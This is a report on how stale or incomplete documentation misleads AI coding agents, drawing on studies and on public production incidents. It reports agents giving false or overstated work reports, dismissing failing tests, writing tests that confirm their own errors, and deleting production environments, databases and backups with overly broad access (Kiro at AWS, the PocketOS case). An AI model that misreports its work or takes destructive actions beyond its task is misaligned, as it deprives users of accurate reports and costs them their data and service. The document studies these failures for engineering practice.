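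A language model annotated these runs, and people had not yet checked a sample of its annotations. For 88 runs, the researchers could compare the step the model chose as the origin with the step that an earlier human label marked as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents notice contrary evidence and recover. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often, but 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one before it was too late, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

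In the payroll example, the most likely warning sign is a test that fails because its data still contains old_rate. That failure could have prompted the agent to recheck whether the column is unused. But the task list already includes removing old_rate from the test data, so the agent would probably treat the failure as expected.

Errors can also become harder to recognise as each stage rewrites the work of the one before. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, put 346 false numbers into a chain of four agents that analysed company filings. One agent extracted the figures, another calculated changes from them, a third wrote a report and the last reviewed it. The paper describes an error that starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and is finally invisible. For example, Boeing's costs are changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion, which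 leads to an "8.3%" increase and then a passage about the company's cost problems. Without the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false numbers at the first stage and 50.9% at the last.

Singh and Pawar also placed an automatic check after each of the first three agents to compare the numbers with the filings. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors respectively. If an error had to slip past each check in turn, and its chance of doing so did not depend on the others, the share that survived would be

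$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

or about 11%. In the experiment, 16.2% survived. The paper attributes the difference to numbers that appeared in another format, but its other results suggest a more basic problem with the model. The three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, hardly more than the 75.4% that the first check caught alone. With independent misses they would have caught 89%. The later checks therefore mostly caught errors that the first had already found, and the three rates can't simply be multiplied.

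Without any checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the final check could only flag errors, while the earlier ones could also pass corrections to the next agent. All the checks also had the true figures for comparison. For old_rate, a check between the search and the summary could restore the missing scope but could not reveal the month-end job from the same repository.

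Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, reports that the vast majority of errors that later stages did not repair began with the planner, but this finding follows partly from how the study assigned blame. In the experiment, a planner, an executor and a critic answered multiple-choice questions in turn, and the planner produced a proposed answer, not a plan of work. Barrak blamed a later role only if it had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so every wrong first answer that nobody corrected counted against the planner.

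The planners' error rates ranged from 7% to 40% on general exam questions and from 1% to 11% on programming questions, depending on the model. The experiment shows that later stages often fail to repair a wrong start, but it is weak evidence about plans for changing software.

Some errors spread further than others. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to false information in question-answering tasks and used this to predict how strongly a whole group would react. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions. How far an error spreads therefore depends on how each agent treats what it receives and on which agents receive its output. An agent that asks for the source of the claim "no longer used" could stop that claim at the planning stage.

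An error can also outlast the session that produced it. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) followed agents through successive changes to the same code and found that errors inherited from earlier changes made up a growing share of later problems. If the agent's next task is to simplify the salary calculation, the agent will start from a table that no longer has old_rate.

### When an agent documents its own change

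An agent that updates the documentation from the changed code can repeat the false claim about old_rate there, but agents usually update documentation only when separately instructed to. Mehtiyev and colleagues examined 732 runs in which agents were asked to repair code, and no agent edited the outdated instruction file.

Several companies now automate parts of such updates. JetBrains offers a workflow that starts when a team merges a change, looks for documentation that the change has made outdated and proposes a new version. The ten-person Aspire team describes on GitHub's blog how it turns merged product changes into proposed documentation, which subject experts then review. Atlassian's *agentic pipelines to swarm documentation* describes a similar process, in which a developer reviews the changes. This process maintains most of the internal documentation for Atlassian's coding agent,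 Rovo Dev.

These workflows start from the code change, which may already contain the mistake. Suppose the payroll company uses one. After the agent drops old_rate, the workflow uses the change and its commit message to add a line to the page about the salary table: "old_rate removed in June because it was unused." The generated summary, the commit message and the page now match each other and the code. A programmer who compares them finds what looks like independent confirmation, although they are all based on one search of one repository.

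A small calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that a check wrongly clears a column in one case out of ten. If two people check separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or one case in a hundred. If the second source merely repeats the first, the chance that both are wrong remains one in ten, however many pages repeat the claim.

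Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a similar cycle in agents that learn from experience. An agent may store a mistaken rule, act on it, and later infer the same rule from the record of those actions, even without seeing the stored version. The researchers call this error reproduction. They found statistical links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it, but these don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

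They also compared agents that stored general rules with agents that stored only records of past attempts, using simulated household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. The agents with records had the higher average success rate in seven of nine comparisons. This fits the idea that keeping the evidence is safer than keeping the conclusion, but rules can do worse for other reasons, such as leaving out useful details.

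Correcting the stored text can help. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a game world had written in its memory file that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. In the payroll system, however, the claim now exists in several places. If someone corrects only the generated summary, an agent could write the same sentence again from the commit message or the page about the salary table.

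A human reviewer can break the cycle if they know something that isn't in the repository. Someone on the operations team might read the new line about old_rate and remember the month-end job. But a developer who checks the line only against the code change will find it accurate, because the column is gone.

The updated page could also mislead whoever investigates the failure. When the month-end job stops because the old_rate column is missing, the company may ask an agent to repair it. The code, the history and the documentation all indicate that the column is obsolete, so the obvious repair is to remove the reference to it from the job. The job would then run without an error but calculate the salaries without the old rate.

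## Why tests, reviews and agents' reports miss the error

Before a change such as removing old_rate reaches production, the agent normally runs tests and reports to the user, and someone reviews the code. These checks catch many ordinary programming mistakes. They are less likely to catch an error that came from a document, because all three often rely on that same document.

### Three outdated instructions from real projects

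Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated instructions from active open-source projects and tracked step by step how agents worked with them. Each instruction was correct until developers moved some code, and later edits to its file left it unchanged. In pyflow, which analyses Python programs, the instruction file gives a command for running one group of tests, but developers moved those tests to another folder in July 2026. In cog, which packages machine-learning models, the file gives the old location of a piece of code. In aghub, it lists the steps for adding an agent to the program, and one step names a folder that has since been moved.

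Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, had to fix 22 bugs, most of which the researchers had planted. Each model attempted every bug with the outdated line in place, with a corrected line and with no line. They ran each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the outdated path.

| Instruction | Outdated line | Corrected line | Line removed |
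|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Agents used the outdated line when their task led them to the command, file or folder it named. Every pyflow fix ended with a test run, so nearly every agent used the command, while no cog task needed the file whose listed location was wrong. In aghub, whether agents followed the line depended on the wording of the bug report. They went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report described only a general area, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. Twelve of those 16 were Sonnet runs in which the report also gave the function's current module.

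Deleting the aghub line did not fully solve the problem, because in 20 runs agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

### How a command that ran no tests counted as a success

The pyflow command starts pytest, a program that runs Python tests. If the folder doesn't exist, pytest runs nothing and ends with an error. But the agents passed its output to a second program, usually tail, which displays only the last lines. When a shell runs two programs joined like this, it normally reports only whether the last one succeeded. Since tail succeeded, the shell reported success for the whole command.

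In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated line, at least one such command ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these commands as an error. An agent could still have noticed from the output, which for the first such command in all 40 Sonnet runs included messages that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku often discarded the error messages as well. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected command.

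The agents nevertheless fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with an outdated line, compared with 240 of 244 with a corrected one. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, 130 then found the right folder or ran real tests, after a median of two calls. Only one case showed detectable extra effort: Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For small bugs in well-tested projects, an outdated path therefore seems to do little harm.

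Only 21 of the 133 affected runs ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch, so users rarely learned about the outdated line. None of these reports proposed correcting the file, and no agent corrected it. The task asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was not a mistake, but the next session will load the same line.

Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the faulty function, and in none of 20 when the bug report was general. With the specific bug report, it usually ran into the problem near the end of the session, while checking its fix, and with the general one, while reproducing the bug. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported nearly every conflict between the instruction file and the code. The difference may arise because a conflict over conventions still exists when the agent writes its report, whereas the agent has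 already got past a missing folder by then.

### Why this recovery may not carry over

When a document gives the wrong location for a folder, an agent discovers the error as soon as it tries to open the folder, and a quick search usually finds the new location. But nothing exposes a false claim about a scheduled job, such as the one about old_rate in the invented order system, until the job runs, long after the session has ended.

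The tasks also made recovery easier. To grade the runs, Mehtiyev and colleagues used only bugs that the project's own tests could catch. Once an agent had found those tests, a failure showed that its work was unfinished. The payroll repository has no test that fails when old_rate disappears, so an agent could recover from every visible obstacle and still deliver the wrong change.

The experiment also covered only one outdated line of each kind and two models from one company. Its results are good evidence about paths and commands, but they give no rate for false statements about caches, queues or schedules.

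### Tests built on the same mistake

An agent that writes its own tests usually draws on the same documents it used for the code. In the payroll example, its test would use a salary table without old_rate, and the test would pass because the payroll program itself doesn't need the column.

*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a related pattern "confirmatory self-testing". In one example, a model wrote a checking program that treated an omitted optional value as empty, although the documentation specified a default. The model's tests with valid input all supplied the value, so none could expose the mistake.

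*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured on a large scale how far an agent's own passing tests can be trusted. Ten agents developed 73 software features in two to ten stages, each time building on their own earlier code. After every stage, the researchers ran hidden tests without showing the agent the results.

The agents ended 73.8% of the stages with a passing test of their own. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The share was only slightly lower, at 45.2%, when the agent's last test had failed. Among stages that followed a failed one and ended with a passing test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. In about 95% of all stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

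Tests that covered every stated requirement did somewhat better, but a test can exercise the right behaviour and expect the wrong result. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests had covered everything and passed while the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the correct result, and in the other 26, it followed from the specifications or the original code. These agents therefore had access to the correct result, unlike an agent working from a wrong or incomplete description.

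*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) suggests that tests miss more bugs when the specification behind them is incomplete. In 450 runs, agents wrote a specification of some code and then tests based on it. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when the specification covered the behaviour the bug had broken, and in 19.4% when it did not. Some bugs may be easier both to describe and to test, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the specification.

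Even a failing test may not stop a wrong change. In *FeatureArc*, agents ended 367 stages with a failing test of their own, and in 321 of them they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it. Running the same test on the original code would have settled the question, but the agents did this in only 23 of the 321 stages before dismissing the failure. Old systems often have tests that have failed for years, so the agents' explanation will often be true there, and a reader of an agent's report will find it hard to tell when it is false.

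A test written by human developers can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a Python web framework. One of Django's components passes text to an output such as the screen. Its "flush" command should force out any text still waiting, but it had no effect. A small open model made the component flush after every write and left the command itself broken. The official test writes text, calls flush, writes again and then checks only whether a flush has happened at some point. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. The change also caused errors with outputs that have no flush function, which had worked before.

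### What a test environment leaves out

Teams usually test software on a separate system to avoid paying real salaries or sending real parcels. That system often starts with an empty cache, an empty queue and a few rows of data, and no other department's jobs run on it at 2 a.m. Even carefully written tests there can't reveal the kitchenware shop's old cached prices, waiting messages or overlapping jobs.

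A test may replace a real queue or database with a mock, a stand-in that imitates its responses. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a mock behaves the way its author believes the real program does. If the documentation incorrectly states that a queue delivers every message exactly once, an agent that relies on it will write a mock that does the same. The tests will then pass even after the agent has removed the check for duplicate orders, because the code and the mock are based on the same error.

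According to *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), giving a mock realistic return values, side effects and errors is as important a challenge as creating the mock. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents add mocks to tests more often than other contributors do. The study leaves the quality of those mocks to future work, so it does not show whether the extra mocking does harm.

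*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to fix a plugin that made a program hang at startup. The agent tested the plugin with a mock in place of the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that it should now start normally. When the user tried it, the program hung again.

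### A system in production whose checks stayed green

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the best record of failures that passed every automatic check. Wu runs a personal assistant based on language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. By June 2026, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and 827 other checks that the system obeys certain rules. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

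For months, 67 of the checks tested nothing. The program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program found no code, so it ran an empty instruction, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check and seeing the check pass.

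*Doc2Harness* (2026) uses the term "vacuous pass" for a test that succeeds without showing what it should. For example, a test that an agent can't read files outside its folder may pass because the agent's reading tool can't read any file.

Other incidents in Wu's record resemble the problems of legacy systems more closely. Wu and an AI collaborator had written, tested, registered and deployed a new daily analysis job, but nobody had added it to the server's schedule, so it never ran. Because it never started, it wrote no log, and bugs in two helper programs hid the missing schedule entry. In another incident, a function looked for a settings file in three places, but in production the file was somewhere else. The function ran without the file for five days without reporting an error. The tests passed throughout because their sample files were arranged according to the same wrong assumption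 about the file's location.

In the longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days because macOS denied the job access to a disk. Because macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. An empty result from an agent's search for old_rate is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean either that there are no matches or that the search could not reach them.

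A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, largely because a failure that a test caught would not have counted as silent. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the rule checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13. In 12 cases, the existing checks missed the incident because nobody had thought of that kind of problem.

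Wu's percentages describe one new system with an unusually attentive owner. The owner classified the incidents with Claude, which also drafted the paper. The failures had many causes, and outdated documentation was not the focus. The record also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet. How each failure happened is more informative than the rates, because almost any organisation with scheduled jobs could have a job missing from a timetable or a check that runs no code.

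### What the agent's report leaves out

People who delegate a task to an agent often read only its report. Yang and colleagues compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents did, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The sessions came from developers of public projects who agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ in companies.

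A separate analysis covered 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and the tests passed. One agent submitted a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the previous version because the new one had not started. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with each challenged claim.

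*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compared agents' descriptions of proposed changes with the code and found a high degree of mismatch in only 1.7%. This much lower figure is compatible with the earlier result because a description can match the code and still include a claim that the agent never established. The commit message that called the column old_rate "unused" included such a claim.

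### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer typically sees the changed lines next to the agent's explanation of them. For old_rate, the lines, the explanation and the generated summary are all consistent, so the reviewer has no visible reason to object.

AI reviewers are good at finding errors that are visible in the material they review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted only about 1% of programs with a planted bug, although prompts that asked for explanations also led them to reject 14% to 16% of correct programs. Reviewers are less reliable when they need outside knowledge to find the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with five short functions, each with one planted bug. AI reviewers caught between none and all of the bugs, depending on how much the code left unexplained about its field. One function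 used the wrong method to interpolate rates, and all five reviews by one model criticised something else and declared the function correct.

The gap between human and AI reviewers is widest for instruction files, the documents that mislead agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole repository each reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns, and together reproduced 6.9%. This measure is strict, since an AI reviewer may raise other valid points. But missing content also accounted for only 5.4% of the AI comments, compared with 24.6% of the human comments, and the AI reviewers commented far more on formatting.

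People can supply the missing fact only if they know it and look at the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-written changes received no review and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written changes considered independent reasoning more important than tests or explanations. That priority is sensible for a change like the removal of old_rate, but the survey recorded only what people said they do.

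### What engineers report about AI-written code

Survey evidence suggests that many teams put code into production without fully understanding it. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) summarises a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex software. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. Their engineers spend an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. In the previous six months, 81% of the leaders had experienced an incident or outage that they linked to AI coding tools.

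Undo sponsored the survey. It sells debugging software, so it benefits if debugging looks like a growing problem. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) names Coleman Parkes as the research firm that conducted the survey. The figures are managers' estimates, and the debugging hours aren't compared with hours from before the companies used AI, so they can't show that AI increased the time spent on debugging.

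Other vendors report similar concerns. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, according to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026). *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems in production, found that most technology leaders rate AI-generated code above human code at review, but 78% see more incidents once it is in production.

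Code may look better at review yet cause more incidents afterwards because reviewers cannot see the dependencies it breaks. But companies that produce more code would also have more incidents, even if each change were as safe as before. The published figures do not separate these explanations or show how many incidents began with a wrong or incomplete document.

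## Production failures and what is known of their causes

Companies seldom publish enough detail about a production failure for an outsider to trace it to a wrong document. The account would have to show what people or agents believed about the system and where that belief came from. The closest public case is a March 2026 incident in Amazon's online shop. According to Amazon, an outdated internal wiki played a part.

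### Amazon's retail incidents of March 2026

On Thursday 5 March 2026, parts of Amazon's website and app stopped working. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage lasted six hours and that there were four high-severity incidents in one week.

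Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting on 10 March. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times report on the meeting's briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one had wide effects, and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. Roytburg adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The newspaper saw both versions, but it isn't clear who made the deletion or why. It could equally have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

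Amazon replied publicly that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon attributed the underlying cause to its own systems, which had allowed an engineering team's user error to have a broader effect than it should have.

As in the imaginary payroll system, a page went out of date, a tool drew a conclusion from it, someone acted on the conclusion, and the result reached production. But an engineer made the change, not a coding agent, and had a chance to question the advice. That chance disappears when the same agent reads the page and makes the edit.

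Amazon's statement leaves out what the wiki page contained, what the tool advised and what the engineer changed. The word "inferred" could mean that the tool repeated a false statement or that it drew a wrong conclusion from a page that was only partly out of date. An engineer who had read the page directly might have made the same mistake, or might have noticed an old date that the tool's answer omitted.

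The kind of tool is also uncertain. Roytburg quotes the statement as saying "an agent" inferred the advice, but the wording on Amazon's page is "an AI tool". The difference matters because an agent might have been able to check the wiki against the code or the live settings, which an assistant that only searches documents could not do.

Amazon's conclusion that the cause was "unrelated to AI" explains only why the error spread so far, since tighter limits would have contained the damage whether the bad advice came from a tool, a wiki or a colleague. The outdated page helps explain why the engineer made the error, and Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to prefer the label "user error".

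### Which incident involved the wiki

Roytburg's headline connects the website crash with the wiki, but Amazon's statement does not specify which incident the wiki affected. An NDTV report based on Business Insider's account of internal documents suggests that it was not the six-hour outage. According to this report, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q partly triggered the problem. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, which followed a production change that someone had released without the formal documentation and approval process. "Documentation" here means a record of the change, so the report does not suggest that anyone relied on a wrong description of the system.

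If the internal documents are right about Q, and Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI tools, the wiki incident was probably the one on 2 March. Its share of the orders lost in the two incidents would then be

$$\frac{120{,}000}{120{,}000 + 6{,}300{,}000} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. This is an inference from second-hand reports, and Amazon's statement neither confirms nor contradicts it.

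Accounts of Amazon's response also differ. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denied. NDTV describes a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems that requires two reviewers for any code change. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two-reviewer rule applies to all changes to those systems, whether or not AI was used.

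### The agent that deleted an environment

In an earlier incident at Amazon, a coding agent reportedly did make the change. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the agent Kiro change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers and settings the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

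Amazon calls the interruption brief and gives no duration. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 geographic regions. No customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that gave too much access, and argues that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

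The permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. It may have lacked information about what the environment contained or how long rebuilding it would take, or it may have had all the relevant facts and judged them badly. Neither Amazon nor the press accounts mention a wiki, an instruction file or any other description of the system, so no public evidence connects this failure to documentation. Amazon's public statements don't explain the agent's choice, though an internal AWS review may.

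Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Neither the employees nor Amazon has given a cause that involves documentation.

### A volume that staging and production shared

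PocketOS, a start-up that makes management software for rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system for testing. Founder Jer Crane, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said the agent ran into an obstacle and tried to get past it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion removed the production data.

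Crane then asked the agent for an explanation, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reproduces part of the answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation on the subject.

Production had a hidden dependency on a volume that the agent treated as part of staging. The documentation was apparently current but unread. AI Eng Simplified, a newsletter, reports that the backups were in the same volume as the database, a fact "buried in Railway's documentation". If so, a correct page about the risk was available throughout. The newsletter also reports that the agent used an access token from the code that allowed it to delete anything in the company's Railway account. As at AWS, broad permissions allowed a wrong assumption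 to cause a long outage.

The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked about its earlier behaviour writes a plausible answer, and the reasons it gives may not have influenced what it did. The session record could confirm that the agent never opened Railway's documentation, but it would be harder to confirm that reading the documentation would have stopped the deletion.

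Another widely reported deletion has no known connection to documentation. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the live system, including years of course data, began to disappear. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that gave the automation a false record of what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS.

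### Knight Capital and the reused flag

Failures of this kind are older than coding agents. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the failure in far more detail than any public account of an AI-related incident. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC.

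Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A flag, which is a yes-or-no marker on an order, switched on a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, and as a result Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, and nobody noticed the fault because the function was not in use.

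In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused the old flag to switch the new code on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag as an instruction to run Power Peg. It processed 212 customer orders and kept sending small orders for each of them, which produced about 4 million trades, or

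$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{212} \approx 19{,}000$$

for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Later, while looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

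Most of this mechanism also appears in the invented kitchenware shop example, and none of it requires AI. The flag had different meanings in the old and new versions, just as the cached price 1999 could mean pence or pounds, and in both cases reverting to the old version caused further damage. The 2005 change broke code that nobody ran, so the error stayed hidden for seven years. A programmer or agent who read only the new version in 2012 would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was a mismatch between that version and the code on one server. An agent could have done several of the human steps, such as choosing a flag that looked free, without changing how the failure unfolded.

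Documentation had a more limited role. The SEC concludes that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server, and that a rule about retesting old code could have exposed the broken counter, but staff had neither. Nobody is known to have relied on a page that wrongly described Power Peg as deleted.

Knight's written description of its risk controls was also incomplete and in places inaccurate. For example, it left out a trading group that accounted for a significant part of the company's orders. Staff had to find the missing content and correct the errors before they could evaluate the controls. The SEC says this description weakened Knight's reviews, but does not present it as a direct cause of the trades.

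An earlier loss had given Knight reason to look more widely. In October 2011 the company used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one trading desk kept using that data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added a test data check to a checklist, but it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

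### Why the cases give no failure rate

These incidents became public for reasons largely unrelated to how common they are. Amazon described the outdated wiki only after the Financial Times had reported on internal documents. Crane and Grigorev chose to write about their own losses. Knight's trades moved share prices, and a regulator investigated. A company that corrects a batch of wrong salary payments has much less reason to publish the cause, so the public record probably overrepresents sudden outages relative to silent failures.

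It also leaves out most errors that someone catches in time. Nolan reports one example from David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code reviews. An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on faulty assumptions about the company's system. According to Loker, the code might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the production database.

Stokel-Walker summarises a survey of engineering leaders in which 81% (243 people) linked a recent incident to AI coding tools. Even if four out of five of them were mistaken about the link, about 49 would still be right, but only a handful of cases have a published cause. The gap is evidence that companies keep most such incidents private, whatever caused them.

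It is also not known how often people and agents rely on old documents without harm. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon's Kiro team that investigates alarms using years of operating instructions, wikis about alarms and notes on past incidents. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and in Somarouthu's example an engineer decides what to do with the diagnosis. The wiki incident in March was similar, in that an engineer acted on advice from a tool that draws on internal documents. This practice would be dangerous if one answer in a hundred caused harm, but safer than many alternatives if only one in a million did. The rate can't be calculated from the March incident because the number of harmless answers is not known.

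Even simple counts of failures by cause are unreliable because the causes are disputed. Amazon's wiki incident could count as an AI failure, a documentation failure or a user error, depending on who classifies it. In the OECD's database, a summary marked as AI-generated attributes the deletion in the PocketOS case to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", while the agent's own account points to a false assumption about the storage volume. A researcher who counted causes from such summaries would not classify this case as missing knowledge of the system.

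Some failures may not have happened yet. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects strange incidents as companies hand more operations work to agents, which he regards as extremely complex software themselves. A fault can also take months to cause a failure when no agents are involved. In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed for businesses worldwide, and Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. According to Microsoft's initial report, as described by Woodruff (2026) in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, the company had released a faulty fix in July that had no effect for more than three months, until a certain kind of load made the servers lock up.

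## Ways to prevent, contain and reverse wrong changes

A team can catch an error, such as deleting old_rate, in the documentation, the plan, the code or the release, and can limit the damage afterwards. Researchers have tested some of the earlier defences with coding agents. Engineers have long used the later ones, such as staged data changes, gradual release and tested backups, but none of the agent experiments described so far included them.

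### Statements that carry their evidence

In the imaginary payroll system, the generated summary listed old_rate as unused. A safer entry would read: "A text search on 3 June found no references to old_rate in the payroll repository. The search did not cover the staff portal or scheduled jobs on other servers. old_rate should not be dropped until operations confirms that it is unused."

The date lets a later reader check whether the code has changed since, and the method shows what the search could have found. The last sentence is an explicit instruction to stop, which worked far better than a condition alone in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

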